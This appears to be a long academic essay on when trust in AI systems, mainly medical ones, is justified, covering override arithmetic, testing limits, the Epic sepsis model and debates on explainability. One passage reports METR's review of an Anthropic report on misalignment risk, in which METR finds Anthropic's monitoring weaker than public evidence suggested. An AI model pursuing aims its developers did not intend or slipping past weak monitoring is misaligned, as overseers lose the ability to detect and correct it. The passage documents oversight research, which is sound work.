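For a yes-or-no task, simple arithmetic shows whether a user's corrections do more good than harm. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors that the user catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the user wrongly overrides. Rejecting one answer to a yes-or-no question means choosing the other, so:

dyad accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

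The first term counts the correct outputs the user accepts, and the second counts the errors the user corrects. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) break accuracy down the same way in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

Suppose a system is 90% accurate and a dermatologist corrects 40% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors and he corrects 40 of them. Whether patients benefit depends on how many of the 900 correct outputs he rejects.

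| Share of correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Correct outputs accepted | Errors corrected | Dyad accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 882 | 40 | 92.2% |
| 4.4% | 860 | 40 | 90.0% |
| 6% | 846 | 40 | 88.6% |

If he wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, the dyad outperforms the system. At 6%, patients would be better off if he accepted everything. To find the break-even point, set the dyad's accuracy equal to the system's:

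*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h* = *a*

(1 − *a*)*h* = *af*

*f* = *h*(1 − *a*)/*a*

With these numbers, *f* is 0.4 × 0.1/0.9, or about 4.4%. At that value, half of the dermatologist's overrides are right, so his involvement raises accuracy only if more than half are.

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a user to improve on it by overriding its outputs. If a system is 99% accurate and a user catches 40% of its errors, the user will do worse than the system alone after overriding more than about 0.4% of its correct outputs. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that users who override too often cannot improve on the system, however perceptive they are. If a system is 90% accurate, a user who overrides more than 20% of its outputs will do worse than the system alone. Only 10% of the outputs are errors, so even if the user catches them all, more than half of the overrides will be mistakes.

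*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a case close to the break-even point. The AI's recommendations were 66.7% accurate, participants followed 81.6% of the correct ones, and their final accuracy was 66.1%. According to the formula, they must have caught about 35% of the errors. At that rate, they could have overridden 17.5% of the correct recommendations and still matched the AI's accuracy, but they overrode 18.4%.

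### What accuracy leaves out

An explanation can raise the joint accuracy of user and system without helping the user recognise errors. Suppose the dermatologist who overrides 6% of correct outputs starts to receive explanations that make him more inclined to accept the system's outputs. He now overrides only 2% of correct outputs, but he also catches only 20% of errors, down from 40%. Joint accuracy still rises from 88.6% to 90.2%. A researcher who measured only accuracy might conclude that the explanations had made him a better judge of the system. For this reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

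*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, like watching a radar screen for aircraft. In those terms, *h* is the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate. A user can always catch more errors by overriding more readily, but this normally produces more false alarms too. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the user has to get better at telling errors from correct outputs.

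Physicians caught more cancers with DermaSensor, but the study established only that their overall ability to separate cancers from harmless lesions did not get worse. Some of the increase may therefore have come from a greater readiness to refer patients rather than from better judgment about which lesions were cancerous.

That may be a good thing if missing a cancer is much worse than making an unnecessary referral. Consider only the cases in which a system predicts "no cancer", and suppose that 90% of these predictions are right. Overriding a correct prediction leads to an unnecessary referral, and accepting a wrong one leaves a cancer untreated. If a missed cancer counts as ten times as bad under the contract, the break-even point is ten times as high, at about 44%. A dermatologist who overrides 6% of the correct predictions then does far more good than harm, despite lowering the dyad's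 accuracy.

The formula also assumes that a user who rejects a wrong answer will give the right one, but users often fail to do so when there are more than two options. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were tested on questions where the AI model had low confidence. Participants who rejected an incorrect suggestion found the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. If the dermatologist found the correct diagnosis at the same rate, his 40 rejected errors would yield only about 12 correct diagnoses, and the break-even point would fall from 4.4% to 1.3%.

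### The debugging objection

Ferrario and Loi consider an objection involving a patient who learns that developers used explanations to find and fix faults in a system before any hospital adopted it. The patient seems to have a reason to trust the system itself, regardless of which physician uses it.

Ferrario and Loi reply that debugging contributes to trust only indirectly. It produces a better system, whose reliability then justifies trust. Developers can measure this reliability without explanations, and how they found the faults makes no difference to a physician. Ferrario and Loi add that people may find a system without explanations harder to accept. But it would be a mistake to consider an explainable system tested on limited data more reliable than an unexplainable one that has succeeded in far more numerous and varied cases.

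They think dyads are different because it is hard to produce large amounts of test data on them. Even if such data existed, hospitals would be unlikely to share it with patients, since it could stigmatise individual physicians. Patients might therefore have to judge a dyad's reliability by whether explanations are available.

This proxy is weak because explanations can lead a physician to override too many correct outputs, making the dyad less reliable, and a patient who knows only that the physician has explanations can't tell whether this is happening. Studies of physicians using a device, like those for DermaSensor, give more direct evidence about the average dyad, though not about the patient's own doctor.

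### Where the argument is weakest

Using an explanation can be a form of monitoring and still reduce total monitoring. Suppose a physician doubts 100 outputs a month and spends five minutes rereading the scan for each one. If explanations let her resolve each doubt equally well in one minute, she spends 100 minutes on checks instead of 500. She monitors less than she would without explanations, as Ferrario and Loi's account of fostering trust requires. They would have to reply that this isn't trust, because she saves time by checking faster, not by believing more strongly that the system is trustworthy. That is correct on their definition, but a hospital that wants to save its physicians' time may not care about the difference.

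Ferrario and Loi's argument is weaker when explanations come before deployment. They accept that monitoring can lead to more trust later, but say explainability can do so only if it has made the system more reliable during debugging. They overlook what the user may have learned from the explanations. In more recent work, Ferrario accepts that what Bob learns about the system from his custom interface may justify fewer checks in future.

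Suppose a physician studies 1,000 scans and their explanations before her hospital adopts an AI system. The system misreads 100 of them. The heatmaps for many of these errors highlight marks left by a portable X-ray machine, so she counts the errors for each machine. The portable machine produced 200 of the scans and 70 of the errors. On the other 800 scans, the system was right 96% of the time. If the contract requires 95% accuracy, she has grounds to stop checking scans from the other machines and keep checking those from the portable one. This would cut her checks by 80%, although the system is no more reliable than before.

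*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* proposes that one party could deliberate about an AI system while another trusts it. A hospital team could study the explanations and write rules about which scans need checking, and the physicians on the ward could follow those rules without questioning each output.

Ferrario and Loi could answer that the error counts, not the heatmaps, justify the physician's decision. They would be right in this example, since the heatmaps only suggested what to count. But error counts can justify relying on a system only under conditions that the test included. Suppose a hospital uses a short decision tree that predicts pneumonia from a patient's age, temperature and oxygen level, and then replaces its X-ray machine. A physician who has read the tree knows that it does not use X-rays, so the new machine gives her no reason to recheck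 the tree's accuracy. She could not have learned this from tests done with the old machine.

Here the explanation itself gives the user grounds to check less, which Ferrario and Loi's argument does not allow for. This works because the tree leaves nothing out. A heatmap of a neural network gives weaker grounds, because the network may also use something the heatmap does not show.

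## Establishing reliability by testing, and whether that is enough

A hospital that wants to use a neural network has to judge it mainly by its behaviour, because nobody can read through it as they could a short decision tree. The hospital can ask experts to assess the outputs, look at records of past use, or test the system on cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a user who relies on this evidence is also trusting the evaluation that produced it.

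### Evidence from behaviour

Suppose a senior radiologist reviews a system's readings of 50 scans and recommends the system to her colleagues. Her recommendation is worth following only if she can tell right readings from wrong ones and the 50 scans resemble those her colleagues will see. It is also more reliable if she read each scan before seeing the system's answer, because seeing the answer first may sway her towards agreeing with it.

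Records of past use come from real patients, but they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose a system examines 1,000 skin lesions, flags 200 for biopsy and clears the other 800, of which 20 are cancerous. The biopsies soon show how many of the 200 flagged lesions were false alarms. The 20 missed cancers may be found only months later at another hospital, and until then the record shows no missed cancers. Records also go out of date. Ferrario treats trustworthiness as relative to time, so a good record from before a software update is only indirect evidence about the current version.

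A test set consists of cases whose right answers the testers know. It can reveal missed cancers because the testers know which of the lesions the system cleared were cancerous. But the answers must be correct, and the cases must not come from the training data, and they must resemble those the system will handle in use. If radiologists supplied the answers, the test will count the system as correct wherever it repeats their mistakes.

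### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system reads 300 scans without a single error. Its true error rate is probably not zero, since a system that occasionally fails can also get through 300 scans by luck. If the true error rate is *p* and errors occur independently, the probability of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

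(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 cases without an error, it gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. At a hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year, the system could therefore still make 200 errors a year.

| Cases tested, all without error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
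|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For very small samples 3/*n* is slightly too high, so the table uses the exact formula. The first row matters for subgroups. If only 15 of the 300 scans came from children, the test is compatible with an error rate as high as 18% in children, even though the upper bound for all patients is 1%. A physician on the children's ward therefore has much weaker grounds for skipping checks than physicians on other wards.

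The bound means that a system with an error rate of 1% would pass such a test about 5% of the time. It does not mean that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. A hospital that tried out 20 systems with a 1% error rate should expect one to pass, and if it bought that system, it would overestimate the system's reliability.

Independence is a strong assumption too. Suppose the 300 scans came from 30 patients with ten scans each, and the system tends to read either all of a patient's scans correctly or none of them. The hospital has then effectively tested 30 cases, and the bound is closer to 10%. More scans from the same patients would hardly lower it. No number of cases guarantees much about a hospital whose patients or records differ from those in the test.

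### A sepsis model that did not transfer

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, developed a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. It built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

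Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This figure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so a model that guesses gets 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's area under the curve was 0.63.

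At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or two-thirds. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient who had sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the cases it caught. It identified only 183 cases of sepsis in which doctors had not given antibiotics in good time.

A later study at the same hospitals suggests how a model like this can look better than it is. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did well when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so the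 model's later scores could draw on tests and treatments that followed from that suspicion. A high score at that stage is accurate but gives the doctor little new information.

Epic's figures came from a large amount of data, so applying the rule of three would not have revealed a problem. But the hospitals needed early warnings for their own patients, and the published figures were poor evidence that the model would provide them. A hospital can guard against this by running a model silently on its own patients and comparing the scores with the patients' outcomes, counting only scores that would have come in time to help.

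### Reliability without understanding

Neither Michigan study needed to explain how the model reached its scores. Some philosophers think that evidence of this kind can be enough for trust as well as for distrust. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed the most developed version of this view, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. On this view, a physician is justified in believing an opaque system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

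A good test score is only part of the evidence that a system is reliable. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, sort the evidence into three groups of "reliability indicators": the technical quality of the system and its data, how well it incorporates established science, and whether its results survive debate among researchers and other communities. For example, a BenevolentAI system identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and BenevolentAI's team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. The debate gave doctors better grounds for using the result, although nobody had examined the algorithm's inner workings.

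The broader evidence is meant to exclude systems that score well for bad reasons. One research team trained a neural network to classify photographs of faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal" and reported high accuracy. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, observes that a computational reliabilist would still reject this system, because experts know that face shape does not reliably indicate criminality. The reliabilist doesn't need an explanation of the network to reject it, because knowing that its only input is a photograph is enough.

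Durán and Pozzi also argue that explanations lead to a regress. Developers usually explain a neural network with a second program, which might be biased or leave out something important. To check the second program, they need a third, and so on. Eventually the user has to accept a program without an explanation, either on faith or because of evidence that it is reliable. But if evidence of reliability is enough to accept the explaining program, it seems it should also be enough to accept the original system.

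This is a strong argument against always demanding a second program to explain the first, but it does not apply to a short decision tree, which needs no other program to explain it. Reliabilists face a similar question, because somebody has to show that their tests are sound. Durán and Pozzi's best answer is that the indicators of reliability come from independent sources, so one can reveal a fault in another, as the Michigan study did with Epic's figures.

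But users often have few indicators, so whatever evidence is available has too much influence on their judgment. Durán and Pozzi call this problem "the tyranny of the few". The hospitals that adopted the sepsis model early had little independent evidence about it, so they relied heavily on Epic's own figures.

They also worry about rare but serious failures. If a system that usually diagnoses cancer correctly tells one patient with a tumour that they are healthy, it still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether physicians may keep relying on it. A contract that sets a separate limit for each kind of error reduces this problem, because a system that misses too many cancers then fails the contract however well it does on other errors. But testing whether a system meets a very low limit takes thousands of cancer cases, which a single hospital may not see in many years.

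### The comparison with medicines

Alex London (2019) defends reliance on opaque systems by pointing out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. He argues that a hospital that rejects a more accurate system for a more explainable one will miss diagnoses and order needless tests. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol. Researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain, but people have trusted it for decades because of clinical trials and because they believe that regulators and doctors want to protect them.

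Babic and colleagues add that understanding a system can also destroy trust. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that ranks patients for organ transplants by accepted medical criteria, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would stop trusting it. They propose that people can trust a system they do not understand if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

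The comparison with paracetamol works less well for a model whose performance depends on local records. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, but the sepsis model's data depend partly on which tests the local doctors order and when, so a result from one hospital may not hold in the next. This is a reason to run more trials, though, and London could accept it without asking for explanations.

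Maya Krishnan (2020) considers whether explanations are necessary for other purposes. She argues that decision-makers don't need them to justify their beliefs, because a reliable process is enough. She also points out that analysts can detect discrimination without explanations by comparing outcomes across groups. When a person's own judgement conflicts with the system's output, she suggests that it may be enough for them to know which features the system considered. This last argument is her weakest, because according to Buijsman, experiments show that giving people lists of important features improves their decisions little or not at all.

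*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) extends the argument to weapons and other military systems. It describes an opaque system that has always worked as intended in tests under a great many conditions, and concludes that people could trust it in most of the senses that psychologists distinguish. It adds that soldiers trust one another even though human beings are also opaque. But the example assumes that the tests covered the conditions that matter, and in war an enemy has good reason to create conditions that the testers did not think of.

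### Baron, Fan and Robertson

The philosopher Sam Baron makes the most direct case against requiring explanations. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) concedes that some kinds of trust require them, but argues that these kinds are inappropriate for AI. He explains why in a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). Someone who trusts a friend to look after her cat may be counting on the friend's goodwill or sense of obligation. To know whether that trust is sensible, she needs some idea of why the friend acts as he does. Like Hatherley, Baron thinks that today's AI systems have no goodwill to count on, so it would be a mistake to trust them in this way, however well their behaviour could be explained.

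That leaves more moderate kinds of trust, such as the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes, or a willingness to hand over authority, as when someone gives a lawyer power of attorney. Baron thinks both can be reasonable if the system has worked well for long enough in varied conditions. For example, testers can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy separately for patients in America, Australia and Europe by comparing its outputs with the diseases those patients turn out to have.

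Baron goes further and denies that anyone has to be able to explain the system. Suppose someone finds an alien device in a field that suggests recipes, and over time she discovers that she likes almost everything it recommends. Baron thinks she can reasonably rely on it even if no human could ever work out how it operates, though an explanation might make her more comfortable.

The recipe device is an easy case. Its owner eats the food, so she finds out at once whether each suggestion was good, and a bad dinner does little harm. A physician may never find out that a patient she sent home had cancer. If the alien device read X-rays, a good record would be evidence of reliability only if somebody had followed up the patients it cleared.

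In *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), Ning Fan replied to Baron that it is not appropriate to trust opaque systems. Robertson, in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), argues that Baron's argument is stronger than Fan allows. On Robertson's reading, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good grounds for expecting the system's past success to continue.

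A long record is a sound inductive basis for predicting the next case only if that case resembles the earlier ones in the respects that affect the system's performance. Someone who doesn't know how the system works may not know which respects those are, and this is the best argument for Fan's side. For example, a hospital could match a test's patients to its own by age and sex but overlook a difference in when doctors order blood cultures.

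Defenders of Baron's view can answer that people find such differences by testing in more places and under more conditions, as the Michigan researchers did. They are right, so explanation is not strictly necessary for trust. But testers can try only the conditions they think of. If they have a correct explanation of what a system uses, they can see which changes to test and sometimes which they may ignore, as with the decision tree that does not use X-rays. Testing can justify the same trust in an unexplainable system, but it usually takes more tests and justifies trust under a narrower range of conditions.

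### Doing the job in the right way

Someone can also do what they were trusted to do and still betray the person who trusted them. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, imagines a client who is strongly committed to fighting climate change and asks a broker to invest her money. The broker knows about her commitment but earns her a good return by buying shares in coal and oil companies. Von Eschenbach thinks she may justifiably feel betrayed. He argues that trust requires good reason to believe that the trusted party will act on one's behalf, which requires some insight into how and why they do the task. Opaque AI systems do not offer such insight, so people can judge them reliable but should not trust them.

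Baron can accept most of this, since he agrees that trust involving moral commitments is unsuitable for AI. The client could also write her requirement into the contract. If the contract rules out fossil fuels, she can check her portfolio without knowing what the broker was thinking. But a contract protects her only against the betrayals she foresaw, whereas a broker who cared about her values would avoid others too.

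Von Eschenbach's own example, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, shows how much outside checks can reveal. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use, with defendants' later offences. Without access to the tool's workings, it found that COMPAS was much more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. Later analysts questioned ProPublica's conclusions about racial bias and raised other serious concerns, which are hard to settle because the tool is secret. Outcome figures can show that a system treats groups differently, but people may still need to know how it works to agree on the cause.

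A similar dispute concerns AI in science. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists can depend on one another's work because they trust colleagues who can take responsibility for it. An AI system cannot take responsibility, and because it is opaque, scientists who depend on it do so blindly. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) agrees that science needs trust between responsible people but denies that opacity prevents scientists from taking responsibility for results they obtained with AI. He considers full transparency too strict a demand because all inference from past cases to new ones carries some risk.

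### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman argues against the reliabilists while granting their assumption that only outcomes matter. On that assumption, a system of criminal trials might count as just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. He leaves open whether reliability justifies belief in a system's outputs, and asks whether institutions may use reliable systems for important decisions. He argues that an accurate system can make outcomes worse, because people usually make the final decision and often use the system badly.

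His most striking evidence is an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate made worse decisions overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked on fewer things, which suggests they had stopped thinking for themselves.

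Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose recruiters with the 75% system catch 60% of its errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct outputs. By the formula for joint accuracy, they are right about 86% of the time. If recruiters with the 85% system catch only 10% of its errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs, they are right about 85% of the time. The better system makes ten fewer errors in every 100 cases, but the recruiters using it correct 13 or 14 fewer.

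People can also ignore a good system. In a study by Max Schemmer and colleagues, participants received advice from a system that was 86% accurate while judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, and the advice did not improve their results.

Telling people how reliable a system is may have little effect on how much they rely on it. Ming Yin and colleagues told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with it 81% of the time and the second group 75%. Feedback on the model's actual performance had a larger effect, but participants who saw it get only 55% of cases right still agreed with it about 75% of the time. A hospital can therefore test a system carefully, publish the results and find that its physicians rely on it about as much as before.

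These experiments show that an accurate system may not improve decisions, but they do not yet show that users need explanations. If final decisions are what matter, a hospital can measure them directly by comparing physicians who use the system with physicians who do not. Such a trial would have exposed the problem with Dell'Acqua's recruiters even if nobody could explain the system. A reliabilist can accept all of Buijsman's evidence and reply that the AI and its user need to be reliable as a pair.

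Buijsman also claims that explanations would help people use systems better, though he admits that the evidence is limited. Most studies of common explanation methods find little or no improvement. He points out that participants in these studies also fail to get better at predicting the system's outputs, and concludes that the methods have not really explained anything to them. That may be true, but it means the studies cannot support his claim. Better support comes from a few experiments with explanations designed to make answers easy to check, and from a study by Nicolas Spatola in which a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles. Participants who received only answers kept relying on the chatbot after it became less accurate, and explanations seemed to reduce this risk.

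His argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The cause was easy to guess, but with subtler errors engineers may not know what to fix without an explanation. People affected by a decision can also need one. An applicant who thinks a bank reasoned badly about her loan cannot challenge that reasoning without knowing what it was, and a table of error rates does not show it. Even if a trial finds the dyad very reliable, she still needs the reasoning, because the dyad could be wrong in her case.

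Buijsman recommends against having people approve outputs that are almost the same as the final decision. He thinks it is better to use AI in a supporting role that lets people explain the decision without referring to the system's hidden workings. He does not conclude that institutions should ban opaque systems.

Good explanations may also take too long to find. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model an explanation as a search for common ground. The explainer knows *N* concepts, and the listener shares *K* of them. The explainer tries one concept after another until they find a shared one from which they can reach the thing being explained. In the simplest version, where every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is *N*/(*K* + 1). With 1,000 concepts, this is 100 attempts if 9 are shared and 10 if 99 are shared.

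Each failed attempt is also evidence that the two have little in common, so both may reasonably give up before finding a connection that does exist, even if they are honest and communicate perfectly. In a short consultation, a physician may then have to trust the system or ignore it. Truong and colleagues consider trust a poor substitute for understanding, because someone who accepts a result without understanding it cannot adapt it to a new situation. They also warn that language models can produce convincing-sounding but wrong explanations, which might lead people to stop asking for real ones.

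### Advice with no correct answer to test against

Testing works only if someone can eventually tell whether an output was right. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, contrasts a system that classifies a mole as cancerous, which a biopsy can check, with one that calls a job applicant a "good candidate". Employers cannot check the second output even by hiring the applicant. She may do well, but someone they rejected might have done better, and reasonable people disagree about what makes a candidate good.

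An explanation seems most useful here, because an employer who knew which considerations led to the recommendation could judge whether they were the right ones. Robbins is sceptical because nobody can verify that the usual kind of explanation, which a separate program produces afterwards, reports the considerations the system actually used. He concludes that such explanations may give researchers ideas but cannot solve an ethical problem with using an opaque system.

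Babic and colleagues offer a partial solution by distinguishing the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that justify the act. If a system recommends an applicant because of her experience in a similar job, the employer can check that she has the experience and decide whether it matters, regardless of how the system produced the recommendation. Her experience may then justify hiring her. But the employer has assessed the applicant himself, so the explanation has made his checking easier without giving him grounds to skip it next time.

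Vardi and Sedoc look for evidence in how a language model's advice changes with the question. Suppose a clinic asks a model whether to open on Saturday mornings or on weekday evenings, and it recommends Saturdays. Their procedure first repeats the question to see whether the recommendation stays the same. It then changes details that should not matter, such as the order of the two options. If the recommendation changes in either test, it has no warrant.

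The procedure next adds relevant detail, such as the fact that many of the patients work at weekends. If the model switches to weekday evenings, its original recommendation has only conditional warrant, and the clinic should find out when its patients work before following it. A recommendation that stays the same under every reasonable added detail has basic warrant. If it also holds for related questions, such as the same choice for a dental practice, it has strong warrant.

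Vardi and Sedoc could not check these ratings against correct answers, so they looked for indirect support. They tested six models on 40 questions that experts had sorted by how much warrant a recommendation should have. For every model, average ratings stayed level or rose as the experts' category rose. On a separate set of 100 questions, people agreed with one another more about recommendations with higher ratings. This association was positive for all seven models compared and statistically significant for six.

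The procedure is better at revealing reasons for doubt than reasons for trust. If a model reverses its advice when someone swaps the options, the clinic has no reason to follow it. But a model consistently biased in favour of Saturdays would pass every test, and people who share the bias would agree with it. Strong warrant in this sense makes it reasonable to stop asking the model the same question again, but not to stop asking whether Saturdays are a good idea.

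### Relying on outside reviewers

Sometimes the people who need the evidence cannot see it. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic claimed that this risk was low for its models as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

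Members of the public cannot assess those examples, so they have to rely on METR much as patients rely on a drug regulator. They have reason to do so because METR is independent, has access to the withheld material and is willing to publish criticism, such as its statement that the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These are reasons to believe METR's account of the evidence, including how weak that evidence is. Even if a reader accepts the verdict of low risk, they do not justify extending it to more capable models, because the verdict rested mostly on what the models of July 2026 could not do.

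## Checking that an explanation is true to the system

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, their area under the curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers still considered the networks too risky to use on patients.

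Another model in the project was a list of readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have denied asthma patients the care that had kept them alive.

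A bigger test set of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the test records also described asthma patients who had received intensive care, so the rule made the model's predictions more accurate. The researchers found the rule only because they could read it.

The researchers never saw the rule in the neural networks, but assumed the networks had learned it too. They could have corrected this one error, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they were more worried about errors they had not thought of. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them change the weight by hand.

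Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. The model predicts risk by adding values from a separate graph for each fact about the patient, plus a few graphs for pairs of facts. It was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with. The graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more intensive care.

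An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. The graphs are faithful because they are the model. A heatmap or written explanation is added to a neural network, so users need evidence that it is faithful.

### Models that recognised the hospital

Neural networks often learn shortcuts, features that accompany the right answer in the training data but are unrelated to the task. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn.

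The COVID-19 images came mostly from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, and the images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore get the right answer by recognising where an image came from. The networks lost half of their performance when tested on X-rays from Spain.

This test showed that something was wrong but did not identify the problem. Heatmaps often highlighted the markers that label the sides of the body, along with arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between images with and without COVID-19, which changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving a patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, although a patient's position does not indicate whether they have the disease.

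Some shortcuts also worked in Spain, where the two groups of patients differed in position in a similar way, so part of the system's remaining performance there also came from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that tests at new hospitals are not enough and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the heatmaps helped identify which experiment to do, but it was the experiment on the images that established the cause.

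Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in image sharpness. If a network can separate the positive from the negative scans, the data contain that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one open collection of COVID-19 X-rays and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. But someone has to think of a shortcut before they can build a detector for it.

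### Two conditions for trust based on reasoning

Jacovi and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a system because of how it reasons. The user must understand the system's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match what the user already considers good reasoning for the task. An unfaithful explanation fails the first condition, however clear it is, because it describes reasoning the system did not use.

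The doctors who read the asthma rule met the first condition but not the second, so they had good grounds for distrust. A layperson might understand the same rule but not know whether it was sound. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that someone who has no idea what good reasoning for a task looks like can't gain this kind of trust, even in a very simple model.

Medical knowledge is not always enough to judge a model's reasoning either. Caruana and colleagues' model gives a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. Doctors seem not to order the test for patients who appear healthy, and the lower risk looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know this. The reasoning is sensible only in hospitals where doctors order tests in the same way.

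In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can meet the first condition for an opaque model. They argue that if an added explanation were completely faithful, the model would no longer be opaque and wouldn't need the explanation. Any explanation that an opaque model does need is therefore unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

This is a good argument against expecting a heatmap to fully explain a neural network, but users often need to know only one thing about a system. Jacovi and colleagues describe a person who wants to be sure that a model does not base its decisions on the number of commas in a text. Testers can check this by adding commas, even if nobody can explain the rest of the model.

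### Randomising the network

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful heatmap as one that identifies all the regions of an image that substantially influence the output and no others. People cannot judge this by eye, because a map that neatly outlines a bird looks right to them whether or not the network used the outline.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

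Two methods passed, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. The plain gradient measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Grad-CAM colours broad regions of the image according to how strongly their features count towards the predicted answer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the model's weights were random. These maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything.

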